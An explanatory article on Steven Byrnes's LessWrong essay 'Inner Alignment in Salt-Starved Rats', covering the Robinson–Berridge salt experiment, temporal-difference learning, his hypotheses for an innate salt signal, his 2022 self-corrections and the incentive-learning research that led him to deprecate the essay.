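# Steven Byrnes's corrections to "Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats"

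## The salt experiment and what Byrnes argued from it in 2020

*Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* is an essay that Steven Byrnes published on the discussion forum LessWrong on 19 November 2020. It discusses an experiment in which rats that had always avoided a cue for very salty water went eagerly to it the first time they encountered it while craving salt. Byrnes argued that standard machine-learning algorithms could not do this, and he proposed a mechanism by which a brain could. He has a physics PhD from Berkeley and worked as a physicist before turning to AI, according to the Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes*. He is now a Research Fellow at the Astera Institute and describes his field as the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities, with a particular focus on brain algorithms. In 2022 he published a list of the essay's errors,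 and in 2024 he marked it as deprecated and directed readers to a replacement, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*.

### Reinforcement learning and inner alignment

Reinforcement learning is learning what to do from a reward signal, a single number that is high when things go well and low when they go badly. Nobody shows the learner the right action. It acts, receives a reward and adjusts its estimate of how good each situation is, so that in time it favours whatever has tended to pay. In temporal-difference learning, a version that Byrnes considers close enough to what the brain does, the adjustment takes two steps:

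error = r + V(new) − V(old)

V(old) ← V(old) + α × error

V is the reward the learner expects from a situation onwards, r is the reward it has just received, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Byrnes's example is someone who goes to eat candy and finds none left. V(old) was high, r is zero and no further reward is expected, so the error is negative and the person expects less on the next trip.

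A learner of this kind may store nothing except these values. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, call this model-free learning. They contrast it with model-based learning, in which the animal or program also builds a model of what leads to what and uses it to predict consequences. A planner that can foresee an outcome still needs an estimate of how good that outcome would be, and the puzzle about the rats is where that estimate comes from.

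Inner alignment is the problem of making a trained agent pursue the goal its designer intended. Choosing a good goal is outer alignment. The term "inner alignment" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which deals with a training process that searches through possible algorithms and settles on one with its own goals, which may differ from the criterion that guided the search. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, instead described a system whose programmers write the learning and planning algorithm by hand. The algorithm learns through one long run, while a separate layer monitors it and sends it rewards to steer it. In this system, inner alignment means that the goals the learner forms match the formula the steering layer uses to compute rewards.

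Programmers cannot write a goal like "make paperclips" directly into such a learner, because it forms a concept of a paperclip only after running for a while. Byrnes thinks the brain is a steered system of this sort and that the same problem applies to the genome. "When short of salt, eat salt" is a useful goal for a rat, but the part of the brain that plans has to learn after birth what salt is and where to find it. The experiment interested him because the rats evidently had this goal before they had ever been short of salt.

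### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, were studying addiction. The dominant view in that field was that a cue attracts an animal only because rewards have followed it before. Robinson and Berridge wanted to know whether a cue with only bad associations could become attractive without new learning. To test this, they needed a bodily state that their animals had never been in. Salt deficiency was suitable because laboratory animals on ordinary diets almost never experience it (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*).

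Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used 12 female rats for the behavioural test. Dayan and Berridge later nicknamed the study the "Dead Sea salt" experiment. In the test chamber, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, such as a tone, followed by a squirt of 9% sodium chloride solution, roughly three times as salty as seawater. Rats will not usually drink water this salty, so each one was fitted with a tube that opened into its mouth. Another lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, followed by a squirt of 17% sucrose solution. A control lever predicted nothing. The solutions arrived whatever the rat did, which makes this a Pavlovian experiment. In an instrumental experiment, the animal's action produces the outcome. Byrnes at first wrote that the rats got the salt water by pressing the lever,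 and fixed the text after Berridge corrected him.

Training consisted of at least 50 pairings of levers and solutions. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sucrose lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

Then, one night, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with furosemide, a diuretic, and deoxycorticosterone, a hormone. These drugs mimic the signals that a shortage of sodium normally produces in the brain, and by the next day they cause a strong appetite for salt. The test that day began with the levers but no salt. At that point, no rat had tasted the strong solution while craving salt.

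The rats approached the lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. After that first appearance, every rat stayed within 8 cm of it. One went to the spot before the lever came out, presumably because the slot in the wall had become part of the cue. Over 80% of the rats also made the tongue and paw-licking movements that rats make when they taste something pleasant, though there was nothing in their mouths. Their behaviour towards the sucrose lever did not change, and they continued to ignore the control lever.

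*Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, which dates the paper to 2014, says the rats changed their behaviour "almost instantly upon injection", but a night passed after the injection first. The rats' new response to the lever was immediate, and Byrnes's argument depends on this.

In the second half of the session, Robinson and Berridge let the salt solution follow the lever again. The rats showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure at the taste as on any previous day, and less than half as many signs of disgust, but the lever became no more attractive. If the rats had been learning the lever's new value from the taste, its attraction should have grown. Five days later, after the rats had had free access to a milder salt solution and their sodium balance had recovered, they partly went back to avoiding the lever. They had not tasted the 9% solution in the meantime, so a new bad experience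 with it did not cause the reversal.

Robinson and Berridge studied brain activity in a separate group of 21 rats by measuring Fos, a protein that neurons produce after a burst of activity. In rats that encountered the salt lever while craving salt, Fos in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region central to motivation, was 1,700% higher than in rats in a normal state. It rose by more than 600% in part of the ventral pallidum and by more than 450% in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons. Craving without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer places and, as Dayan and Berridge note, no significant increase in the ventral tegmental area. The reward circuit seems to have responded to the combination of cue and need. The percentages are rough because each of the four conditions had only about five rats. An increase in the orbitofrontal cortex was not statistically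 significant.

The behavioural result is more reliable. Only twelve animals were tested, but the change was large and appeared in essentially all of them. Byrnes gave much the same reasons for taking the result at face value, and also cited the control lever and the fact that Robinson and Berridge seemed to have tested a single, plausible hypothesis. They raise one reservation, which is that the sucrose training may have taught the rats that a metal lever can be attractive, making the switch easier. This cannot explain why the switch happened for the salt lever and not for the control.

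### Why past reward could not have taught the rats

Applying the two steps of temporal-difference learning to the rats shows the difficulty for reinforcement learning. Each squirt of brine is a negative r, so over 50 pairings the lever's value falls well below zero. The injections don't change that stored value, because the rule updates V only when the rat encounters the lever and something follows or fails to follow. When the lever first appears the next day, its value is still negative, so the rat should back away. If the lever then keeps appearing without the brine, r is zero, the errors turn positive and the value rises towards zero, but no higher. At best, this kind of learning could have produced indifference after many trials of the test, but the rats gnawed the lever on the first trial.

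A rat with a model of the world can predict that the lever means salt, but it still needs a value for the taste of salt, and all its memories of intense salt are bad. Dayan and Berridge describe planning as a search through a tree of possible futures that end in outcomes with values attached, and the rat's tree had no outcome for "nice saltiness". A cautious learner might respond to the unfamiliar bodily state by exploring. But Byrnes pointed out that the rats acted as if they knew that very salty things were now good, not as if they were newly unsure about the lever.

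Byrnes had originally written that reinforcement learning could not do this. Adam Gleave, a machine-learning researcher, objected in the comments that many model-based programs can compute the reward for any state, even one they have never visited, and so could easily do the task. Byrnes agreed and narrowed the claim to learners that learn about reward only by observing past rewards. He gave two game-playing programs from DeepMind as examples. MuZero has to learn a model of its rewards from experience, while AlphaZero can look up the true reward of any position it considers. Gleave accepted the new wording.

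That left the possibility that a rat's brain works like AlphaZero, which Byrnes doubted. An animal's true reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, on hormones and on calculations in deep brain regions that involve millions of neurons, and he found it unrealistic that the brain could run all of that on a hypothetical case. He also could not see how the planning part of the brain would send such a case to those systems. Finally, he thought there was good evidence that the planning part chooses among thoughts using learned reward predictions, which is hard to reconcile with direct access to the true reward. These are arguments from plausibility, and the rat data provides no direct evidence for or against them.

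Two other explanations are easier to rule out. The rats were not imitating, because they had never watched another rat with a lever. The response also cannot be an inborn reflex to the cue, because the experimenters chose arbitrarily to pair that lever and sound with salt.

The rats learned that the lever signals salt, but their knowledge that salt is good for an animal short of sodium was not learned, so it must have come from the genome. Fairly direct evidence shows that the value of tasted salt depends on the body's needs. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), dopamine neurons fall below their normal activity when a rat with enough sodium tastes salt. After sodium depletion, they respond to the same taste with larger peaks than they do to sucrose. The rats in the Dead Sea salt experiment made the same switch before they had tasted the salt while depleted,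 and Byrnes set out to explain how.

### An innate circuit that rewards the expectation of salt

His explanation depends on a division of the brain he had described a little earlier in *My computational framework for the brain* (2020). The "neocortex subsystem" consists of the neocortex, the hippocampus, and parts of the thalamus and basal ganglia. It starts as a blank slate, builds a predictive model of the world from patterns in its inputs, and chooses thoughts and actions it expects to bring reward. The "subcortex" contains mostly inborn circuits and provides the rewards. It understands only a small, fixed list of things that mattered in evolution, such as faces, spiders and certain tastes.

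The two parts therefore have trouble communicating. Byrnes wrote in reply to a commenter that the items in the neocortex's model are unlabelled as far as the genome is concerned. The salt lever might be item number 123456 in one rat's head and something else in another's, so evolution cannot have hardwired a connection from "salt lever" to "reward". This is less puzzling to people who doubt that the mind starts as a blank slate. Byrnes imagined the psychologist Steven Pinker replying that rats are born with a module for diet, another for navigation, and so on, already set up to work together. He answered that there is good evidence that the whole neocortex runs much the same learning algorithm, and that he could not imagine how learned content would fit into inborn modules. He admitted that the second reason "sounds stupid" and that there might be an answer he had not found.

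In Byrnes's proposal, some signal reaches the subcortex whenever the neocortex represents the taste of salt, whether the animal expects it, remembers it or imagines it. Under a single inborn rule, the neocortex receives a reward if that signal is on and the body is short of salt. On the day of the test, the lever appears and reminds the rat of salt. This turns on the signal, and because the rat is short of sodium, the reward follows. The thought of going to the lever becomes appealing, so the rat goes. The proposal also fits the other results reasonably well. The control lever doesn't remind the rat of salt, so it gains no appeal. Once the rat has recovered its sodium, the rule no longer applies, which would end the salt lever's attraction without any new learning.

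Byrnes thought the rule itself was innate. He called this a guess from first principles, because the circuit need not be complicated and an animal that had to learn by trial and error how to keep its salt in balance would often die.

Readers soon noticed that if thinking about salt brings a reward, a salt-starved rat could sit in a corner and daydream about salt. Byrnes replaced the rule with one based on changes in s, the strength of the salt signal. While the body is short of salt, the reward at each moment is proportional to the rate at which s is rising, and it is negative when s falls. The rat gets some reward when it first thinks of salt and more as the thought becomes a definite plan, but it gets an equal negative reward if it drops the idea without having eaten any salt. Over any period, these rewards add up to the difference between s at the end and s at the start, so a daydream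 that begins and ends with s at zero brings no net reward. Byrnes suspected that this rule was related to potential-based reward shaping, a machine learning technique that guides a learner with extra rewards that cancel out in the same way. He later withdrew this part of his explanation of the salt experiment.

### Three hypotheses for the salt signal

All of this assumes a signal that distinguishes thoughts of salt from other activity in the neocortex. Byrnes offered three hypotheses about its source, in the order they had occurred to him over the previous year or so.

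Hypothesis 1 is that the brain reads the salt prediction directly out of the neocortex. Many theorists hold that the neocortex constantly predicts its own inputs and revises its model when a prediction fails. If so, the genome could route the signal from the salt taste buds to one spot in the neocortex and run a second wire out of that spot to carry the prediction for that input. The second wire would be active shortly before the rat tasted salt, and also when the rat only imagined it. Byrnes gave this idea little weight because he knew of no independent evidence for such a wire, and what he had learned about the outputs of the neocortex made him doubt that they carry this kind of information. He did not reject it, because the prediction must exist somewhere in the tissue and he expects evolution to use every workable method it stumbles on.

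In Hypothesis 2, the neocortex learns to report its own thoughts. It has a dedicated output line, which Byrnes called S, and the subcortex sends a reward whenever S is active while the rat is tasting salt. Over a lifetime of meals, the neocortex learns to activate S along with the taste. Because it uses the same model for imagining as for perceiving, it also activates S when the rat imagines salt. *My computational framework for the brain* contains an earlier version of the idea, with pain in place of salt. If the neocortex is rewarded for cringing before something hurts, it will learn to cringe faintly at the thought of pain, and the subcortex can detect that cringe.

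Byrnes saw a small problem here, which was that the habit would take a while to form. The larger problem was that once the rat is short of salt, an active S brings a reward whatever the rat is thinking about. The neocortex could learn to switch S on whenever the rat was salt-deprived, and the signal would then carry no information about thoughts of salt. He could not immediately see what would stop this, which left him "pretty skeptical". In 2022 he found the objection less compelling than he had thought.

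Hypothesis 3, Byrnes's favourite "by far", gives the job to a separate supervised learner. It came out of his October 2020 post *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain*, about a kind of learning he had left out of his framework. In his illustration, the feedback in reinforcement learning is only "you messed up", while in supervised learning it is "you messed up—you should have moved your leg". The brain can often supply this second kind of correction, but it tends to come too late to act on. For example, once a ball has hit someone in the face, it is obvious that they should have flinched. A supervised learner can use these late corrections to find the warning signs, so that next time the flinch comes early.

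For salt, the taste buds supply the correcting signal. The learner also receives input from a more or less random assortment of neurons in the neocortex, none of which needs a label. The October post describes a simple way the learner might use these inputs. It would divide how often each input is active just before the correcting signal by how often that input is active in general, then connect the inputs with a high ratio to the output. After some meals, or some squirts of brine, the output comes on when the neocortex enters one of the patterns that usually precede the taste of salt. The same patterns recur when the rat remembers or imagines salt, so the output comes on then too and provides the signal that the inborn rule requires.

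This avoids the weakness that Byrnes saw in Hypothesis 2, because the learner is trained on whether salt arrives, not on whether the rat gets a reward. The neocortex can still partly influence the signal, and it benefits from any thought that falsely triggers the salt detector. The October post describes a conflict of this kind, in which a person enjoys being frightened but their amygdala learns, after a few viewings, that a particular scary film is harmless.

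The reasons Byrnes gave for preferring Hypothesis 3 were mostly about engineering. The learner it proposed would pick up the right patterns quickly and reliably, and the solution seemed obvious to him in retrospect. He also liked that it carried over to the design of AI systems. His anatomical evidence was weaker. He placed the learner mainly in the amygdala because, in the literature, both the amygdala and the cerebellum appear to do supervised learning. The cerebellum does this for precisely timed movements of single body parts, such as a blink, and the amygdala for looser responses that involve the whole body. He claimed only that this "at-least-vaguely" matched what he had read, and within months he was naming other regions. The salt experiment could not settle whether the learner is in the amygdala, since Robinson and Berridge do not report increased Fos there.

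## What the 2022 self-review corrected

Byrnes began correcting *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* long before he reviewed it. After hearing from Kent Berridge, he fixed his account of the lever and added in the comments that the rats still behaved as if the lever were responsible for the salt water. But he left in place an explanation further down, in which a rat imagines nibbling the lever, finds the thought appealing and does it. That explanation makes sense only if nibbling produces salt, and Byrnes did not address the inconsistency until 2022.

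### Why the thought of salt cannot be the reward

The other early correction concerned the inborn rule that was supposed to reward a salt-starved rat for thinking of salt. The commenter adamShimi pointed out that such a reward would strengthen whatever the rat did next, useful or not. Another commenter, ADifferentAnonymous, compared the rat's task to choosing dinner. People imagine several dishes, notice which one appeals and order it, but they don't feel much urge to fantasise about the food while they wait.

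Byrnes replied that he had confused reward with the prediction of reward. He rewrote the rule in terms of the reward prediction error (RPE) from temporal-difference learning, r + V(new) − V(old).

Suppose that the idea of eating salt raises the reward a rat expects from 0 to 10. The rat has eaten nothing yet, so its reward is zero and the reward prediction error (RPE) is +10. If it then gives up the idea, its expectation falls back to 0 without any reward, and the RPE is −10. If it instead eats the salt and receives a reward of 10, the reward offsets the fall in expectation and the RPE is zero. Byrnes suggested that an animal does whatever gives the highest RPE at each step, which would make the rat inclined to take up the idea of eating salt and reluctant to drop it.

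He soon moved to the rule based on changes in the salt signal, which he considered simpler and equivalent. With invented numbers, a rat that thinks of salt, forms a plan and then abandons it would fare like this:

| What the rat does | Expectation of salt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Has no thought of salt | 0 | |
| Thinks of salt | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Forms a definite plan | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Gives up the plan | 0 | −0.9 |

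The rewards add up to zero. If the reward had matched the expectation at each moment, the rat would have received 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 from the same episode, and more from a longer daydream.

ADifferentAnonymous noticed that the two versions are not quite the same, because an animal can learn to predict a reward, while an error is by definition a surprise. A hungry person who decides to imagine a meal briefly and then stop might get a reward of, say, +0.9 from the thought, but would also expect to lose 0.9 on stopping. The RPE is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0 = 0, so the daydream brings no gain. The sizes of the reward and the expected loss still carry information, because both would have been larger for a better meal. ADifferentAnonymous took this to explain how people can find out what they would enjoy without becoming addicted to imagining it.

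An animal might still imagine food forever and so avoid ever incurring the second half. ADifferentAnonymous thought the effort of continuing to imagine it would prevent this. Byrnes added that an animal cannot expect whatever it likes, since the neocortex discards predictions that experience has refuted. Someone who opens an empty cupboard hoping food has appeared will also think "I am fooling myself", and earlier disappointments have made that thought unpleasant.

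### The annual review

LessWrong's users reassess old posts once a year. They vote on which posts deserve attention, discuss them, then vote again. The announcement of the discussion phase, *2020 Review*, invited users to ask what each post had added and whether it was "epistemically sound". The organisers also wanted to improve the site's long-term feedback and rewards for writers, according to the announcement of the final round, also called *2020 Review*.

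*Voting Results for the 2020 Review* records that users nominated 400 posts from 2020, that the 121 with at least one written review advanced to the final vote, and that 211 people voted. Byrnes's essay qualified with two reviews. In one, Gunnar Zarncke wrote that Byrnes's posts had together helped him understand motivation and learning. He thought the best post in the series was not from 2020, and suggested honouring either this essay, for being compact and self-contained, or the longer *My computational framework for the brain*.

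Byrnes wrote the other review himself. His note at the top of the essay dates the corrections to 2022, and the vote closed on 25 January, so he probably wrote them that month. Readers seem to have valued them, since the self-review ranks seventh when sorted by "top" on the *Reviews 2020* page of the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for alignment research.

Byrnes described his six points as little things that he had got wrong or explained poorly. He later thought he had put the salt learner in the wrong part of the brain and misdescribed why the rats nibbled the lever. He had also explained the comparison of Hypotheses 2 and 3 poorly. The other three points instead record what he had learned since 2020.

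### A new map of the brain

The first correction replaces the division between neocortex and subcortex with one between a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem, based on whether a circuit learns from scratch during the animal's life. The Steering Subsystem consists mostly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Learning Subsystem is everything else, in particular the cerebellum and the whole telencephalon, the large part of the brain that includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and striatum.

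The old boundary fit awkwardly with Byrnes's own theory. He had put the supervised learner of Hypothesis 3 in the amygdala, yet in a reply to a commenter he listed the amygdala with the brainstem, among the parts that steer the neocortex. The new boundary puts the amygdala on the learning side. The rest of the explanation of the salt experiment changes little. The inborn rule about salt now belongs to the Steering Subsystem, and the signal it depends on still has to come from a part that learns.

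Byrnes made the same change, from "blank slate" to "learning-from-scratch", in his review of *My computational framework for the brain*, which also appears on the Alignment Forum page. He reported there that, on rereading the post, he was "only slightly embarrassed" to have his name on it.

In his second point, he moves the salt learner out of the amygdala. In 2020 he believed that only the amygdala and the cerebellum did supervised learning, but by 2022 he thought that parts of the neocortex did too. He now favoured the anterior insula, the front of a fold of cortex hidden beneath the brain's outer surface, or preferably a loop from there through the ventral striatum and thalamus and back to the cortex. He had already revised his answer once, in a note added to *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* about six months after publication, where he wrote that he should perhaps have named the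 medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum. He also wrote there that he had become more confident in Hypothesis 3 itself.

The evidence for counting part of the insula among the supervised learners was fairly weak. A commenter, JenniferRM, had searched for brain-imaging studies of food and found a review article reporting that the insula responds to the sight, smell and taste of food, and that the response varies with the calories in the food and the state of the body. Byrnes agreed that the region might well predict how good eating something would feel, but said he had based his classification on a single quotation from a 2017 work by Wise, which grouped that part of the insula with the prefrontal cortex.

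The salt experiment supports some of this. Robinson and Berridge found the largest rise in Fos, a marker of recent neuron activity, in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. They give no figure for the insula. They report that Fos rose by more than 550% in the infralimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal area that Byrnes had named in his earlier note, so these measurements support his second answer better than his third. Neither result identifies the salt learner, because Fos shows that neurons were active but not what they were computing. The amygdala may also be involved in another way, since Robinson and Berridge note that aldosterone, a hormone that rises when sodium runs short, acts on neurons in its central nucleus.

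### Why the rats nibbled the lever

Byrnes's third correction changes the explanation of the rats' behaviour. He had described their approach to the lever as a foresighted plan to get salt. In 2022 he acknowledged that nibbling the lever had been pointless throughout the experiment.

In Byrnes's new explanation, salt water normally gets into a rat's mouth because the rat is drinking it. When the brainstem receives a signal that something very good is about to happen, the cause is usually whatever the rat is thinking of doing, so a sensible inborn response is to make the rat do it immediately and vigorously. In a Pavlovian experiment, the salt arrives regardless of what the rat has in mind, but the response still occurs and acts on whatever thought is present. When the lever has just slid out of the wall, the rat is attending to the lever. Attending is not an action, but it overlaps with the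 first stage of an obvious one, going over to nibble the lever.

Under this account Byrnes no longer needed the reward that follows changes in expectation. He still thought it was right in other situations, "just probably not here". He did not spell out why, but that reward was meant to keep a rat committed to a plan until it had eaten the salt, and a rat gnawing a useless lever has no such plan to complete. The data is compatible with the change. The test began with ten appearances of the lever without salt, and the rats kept approaching it, sometimes more eagerly than at first. A burst of vigour each time the lever appears would explain this just as well as a plan that fails ten times in a row would.

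The correction leaves the main puzzle unsolved. Something in the brain still had to treat the expectation of intense salt as good the first time it was good, and it could not have learned to do so from past reward. Byrnes revised his view of what happens after that.

He also said that the rats' behaviour in such experiments is underdetermined, since different animals will have different things in mind. He cited the difference between sign-tracking and goal-tracking rats as evidence. In the usual test, a lever appears and a food pellet then drops into a dish elsewhere. Sign-trackers go to the lever and goal-trackers go to the dish.

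Robinson and Berridge had looked for this difference. They gave three quarters of their rats the pellet test beforehand to find out each rat's type, then compared the two types in the salt experiment. The two types approached the salt lever equally. If each rat's response had depended on what it happened to be thinking, the responses might have varied more, but every rat stayed close to the lever.

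This does not refute Byrnes's explanation. The salt experiment had no dish for goal-trackers to visit, since the solution went straight into the rat's mouth wherever it was standing. A lever that had just emerged with a distinctive sound was probably the most noticeable thing in the chamber for all the rats. Earlier training with the sucrose lever may also have made nibbling the obvious response to a lever. Robinson and Berridge limited their conclusion about goal-trackers to set-ups of this kind. But the contrast Byrnes cited comes from experiments with a dish, and does not support his account here. He seemed aware that the account was loose, and ended the point with "maybe we shouldn't think too hard about the details".

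### Two learners with different training signals

The fourth point concerns the difference between Hypothesis 2, in which the neocortex earns rewards for reporting that it is thinking of salt, and Hypothesis 3, in which a separate supervised learner detects such thoughts. Byrnes had presented the important difference as reinforcement learning versus supervised learning. In 2022 he still thought this distinction mattered in general, but not for the salt experiment.

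Byrnes now put more weight on whether there is one learner or two, using salivation as an example. Nobody can salivate profusely just by deciding to. Vividly imagining a salty cracker helps a little, and fetching a real one from the pantry works better. So one system makes deliberate choices and another controls saliva, and each learns from its own training signal. ADifferentAnonymous had used a similar example in 2020, arguing that imagining a feast makes all hungry people salivate but doesn't make all of them happier.

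The two learners can work against each other. Whenever a person uses imagination to make themselves salivate and then eats nothing salty, a correction makes the second learner harder to fool next time. Byrnes allowed that the two might be unevenly matched and that the deliberate system might end up in control.

This weakened his main objection to Hypothesis 2, that the neocortex could learn to send the salt signal whenever the rat was short of salt, whatever the rat was thinking about. Presumably he had realised that Hypothesis 3 has a version of the same problem, since only repeated correction stops the neocortex from triggering the salt detector falsely. He also argued that two systems, one maximising A and the other B, are not fundamentally so different from one system that maximises A + B.

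That last concession probably goes too far. Suppose that a false salt signal lowers accuracy by 1 point and raises reward by 3. A single learner that maximises the sum of accuracy and reward will send the false signal. A separate learner that maximises only accuracy will not, although the neocortex can still try to mislead it. The difference therefore matters most in the situation that had made Byrnes sceptical of Hypothesis 2. He still preferred Hypothesis 3 because he thought the two would differ in how the brain implements them and how fast they learn.

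### One hypothesis dropped and one literature discovered

In his one-sentence fifth point, Byrnes wrote that he opposed Hypothesis 1 more confidently after learning more about the neocortex. Hypothesis 1 is the idea that the brain reads its prediction of salt directly out of the neocortex, and he had declined to reject it in 2020. He cited no new finding against it, so readers have little to check.

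In the sixth correction, Byrnes acknowledged research on incentive learning that he had known nothing about. Those experiments seem to contradict the salt experiment, because the rats in them have to learn by experience how good something is in a new bodily state. A reader who accepted the 2020 essay's claims might have expected those rats to succeed on the first attempt.

This was the most consequential gap, and Byrnes could have found it earlier, because Robinson and Berridge discuss the conflict in the paper his essay is about. They contrast their result with reports that salt-hungry rats had failed to pursue actions that would have brought them salt, and they cite 1986 work on the subject by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. Byrnes wrote in his review that he had a draft on the topic. He published it as *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* on 25 June 2024, and it replaced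 the essay.

### What the review left alone

Neither the early corrections nor the review fixed the essay's mistake about the timing of the injections. Byrnes had made it twice, the second time when explaining why he trusted the experiment. The mistake does little harm to his argument, but it could lead a reader to think that the drugs acted on behaviour within moments.

A later commenter, Ben Smith, raised a different complication. He had written a paper about a related experiment in which rats normally liked a moderately salty solution and disliked a very salty one. When short of salt, they liked both but still preferred the moderate one. If a single signal of salt need set the value of salt, the saltiest solution should have become the favourite. Smith's paper explains the preference as the combined effect of several separate systems that regulate salt. Byrnes's inborn rule depends only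 on whether the body is short of salt and whether the rat expects to taste it. That is enough to explain the lever's sudden appeal, but not how much a rat wants a particular concentration.

### Byrnes's changing verdict

Byrnes opened the 2022 review by calling the essay "correct in spirit" and part of his journey towards a good understanding of neuroscience. He described all six corrections as small. By 2024 he had put a second note above the first, marking the essay deprecated and saying it had "some kernels of truth but also lots of mistakes and confusions".

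Later, a reader asked him in the comments whether the essay was still worth reading or the replacement now covered everything relevant. Byrnes said he no longer recommended the essay.

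## Why rats sometimes know at once and sometimes have to learn

Byrnes heard about incentive learning from Patrick Butlin, and it became the main subject of the 2024 essay that replaced *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*. The best-known experiments are by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. They trained hungry rats in a cage where pressing a lever produced sugar-water and pulling a chain produced food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices so that the rats couldn't learn anything new from using them. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though the lever had produced the drink.

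In a related experiment, the rats first spent some sessions, some of them hungry and others thirsty, in a cage without the lever or chain, where they occasionally got pellets and sugar-water. When Dickinson and Balleine later tested all of them thirsty, the rats that had drunk sugar-water while thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. The others still showed no preference. Rats apparently have to drink sugar-water while thirsty to learn how good it is in that state, whereas the rats in the salt experiment needed no such experience.

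The earlier failures that Robinson and Berridge contrast with their result also involved salt, and ended only once the rats had tasted it while craving it. So even if salt is a special case, because running out of it can kill an animal, that alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Robinson and Berridge think their rats succeeded because a distinctive cue had come to represent salt. They point to earlier experiments in which sodium-depleted rats drank more of an almond or banana solution that had once come with salt, or went straight back to a place where they had found it.

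### A state factor added to a learned value

Robinson and Berridge describe the switch with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. For a cue that the outcome follows immediately, it comes down to this:

attraction now = learned value + log κ

The full version also adds the discounted value of whatever comes later. The factor κ (kappa) represents how the current bodily state affects the brain's reward circuits. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0.

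Suppose training has given the salt lever a learned value of −2. In the ordinary state, log κ is 0, so the lever's attraction is −2 + 0 = −2 and the rat backs away. If a craving for salt raises log κ to 4, the attraction becomes −2 + 4 = +2, and the rat approaches. The learned value has not changed, so the lever should become unattractive again when the craving ends.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* applies the formula not only to salt but also to amphetamine, which can increase the pull of a cue for sugar. Dayan and Berridge say the formula quantitatively describes the effects of several appetites, satiety and drugs.

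The model's weakness is that nothing in it singles out the salt lever. If log κ were 4 for every cue, a control lever's value would rise from 0 to +4, and a sucrose lever's from +3 to +7. In the experiment, only the salt lever's appeal changed. So κ has to rise for the salt lever alone, but a stored value of −2 contains no information about salt, since a lever that predicted an electric shock could have the same value.

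Dayan and Berridge themselves point out that to apply the right κ, the brain needs information about which outcome the cue predicts, which a bare value doesn't include. They conclude that the formula describes the result of the switch without explaining how the brain produces it. Robinson and Berridge likewise say that the switch requires a sensory memory of saltiness, separate from the memory of how unpleasant it was.

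### Cues that bring the taste to mind

Dayan and Berridge therefore argue that Pavlovian prediction can be model-based. Computational modelers had usually assumed that a Pavlovian cue acquires a stored value. In their account, the salt lever makes the rat expect a salty taste, and the rat's current state determines how valuable that taste is. This explains why the switch affected only one lever.

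The rat might not need an elaborate model for this. Pavlov suggested that a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory regions of the brain as the outcome it predicts. Pigeons, for example, peck a key differently depending on whether it signals food or water. The cue only partly substitutes for the outcome, since a hungry rat that has learned to expect food when another rat arrives will greet and groom that rat rather than try to eat it.

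But if rats can work out the value of an outcome in a new state, the thirsty rats should have preferred the sugar-water lever. Dayan and Berridge discuss an explanation that Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005. The thirsty rat may have two estimates of what pressing the lever is worth, one from planning and one from habit. The planning estimate accounts for the new thirst but is uncertain because the state is unfamiliar. The habit estimate doesn't account for the thirst, so the unfamiliar state adds no uncertainty to it. If the brain uses the more certain estimate, the rat will act on habit until it has drunk sugar-water while thirsty. A Pavlovian prediction could be less uncertain than a plan because it doesn't involve estimating whether an action will work.

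That is a reasonable explanation, though Dayan and Berridge leave open whether Pavlovian and instrumental predictions share one mechanism. Some evidence suggests they don't, since drugs that block dopamine receptors weaken a cue's effect on motivation but leave incentive learning intact.

They acknowledge that their account also lacks an algorithm that gives the remembered taste its new value. The 2024 paper *Reward Bases* supplies part of one. In its model, the brain learns a separate value prediction for each type of reward and weights each prediction by the animal's current needs. The model reproduces the immediate changes in dopamine activity when rats that can press levers for food or sucrose have had their fill of one. For the salt lever, though, the weight on salt would have to go from negative to positive in a state the rat had never been in, so something other than experience has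 to set that weight.

Byrnes thinks innate circuitry explains why rats sometimes know at once and sometimes have to learn. This is why he dislikes the label "model-based", which covers both the world-model that the cortex learns and the inborn rules about bodily needs. He regards these as completely different things.

### A planner that can look up the reward

Adam Gleave's objection in the comments on *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* could fill the gap in another way. He imagined a toy version of the task with two yes-or-no facts, whether the agent is short of salt and whether there is salt water, and two actions, pressing the lever or doing nothing. The agent learns by exploring that pressing brings salt water. Once it is short of salt, its planner computes a positive reward for salt water in the new state, so the agent presses. The toy version assumes that pressing the lever delivers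 salt water, as Byrnes's essay did at the time.

This works only if the planner can compute that reward, which AlphaZero can do and MuZero cannot. Gleave thought this ability was the key to the rats' success, and saw no other general way to solve the problem from so little data. Byrnes replied that the rats had no data at all on strong salt in the salt-deprived state.

Incentive learning is a better argument against Gleave's explanation than Byrnes's doubts in 2020 about whether a brain could look up the true reward for any imagined outcome. A rat that could do this would not need to drink sugar-water while thirsty to learn its value. Gleave's planner explains the salt experiment but wrongly predicts that the thirsty rats would also know at once. Gleave could limit the lookup to certain tastes or to events about to happen, but he would then need to explain the limit.

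### Two ways for a bodily state to change a decision

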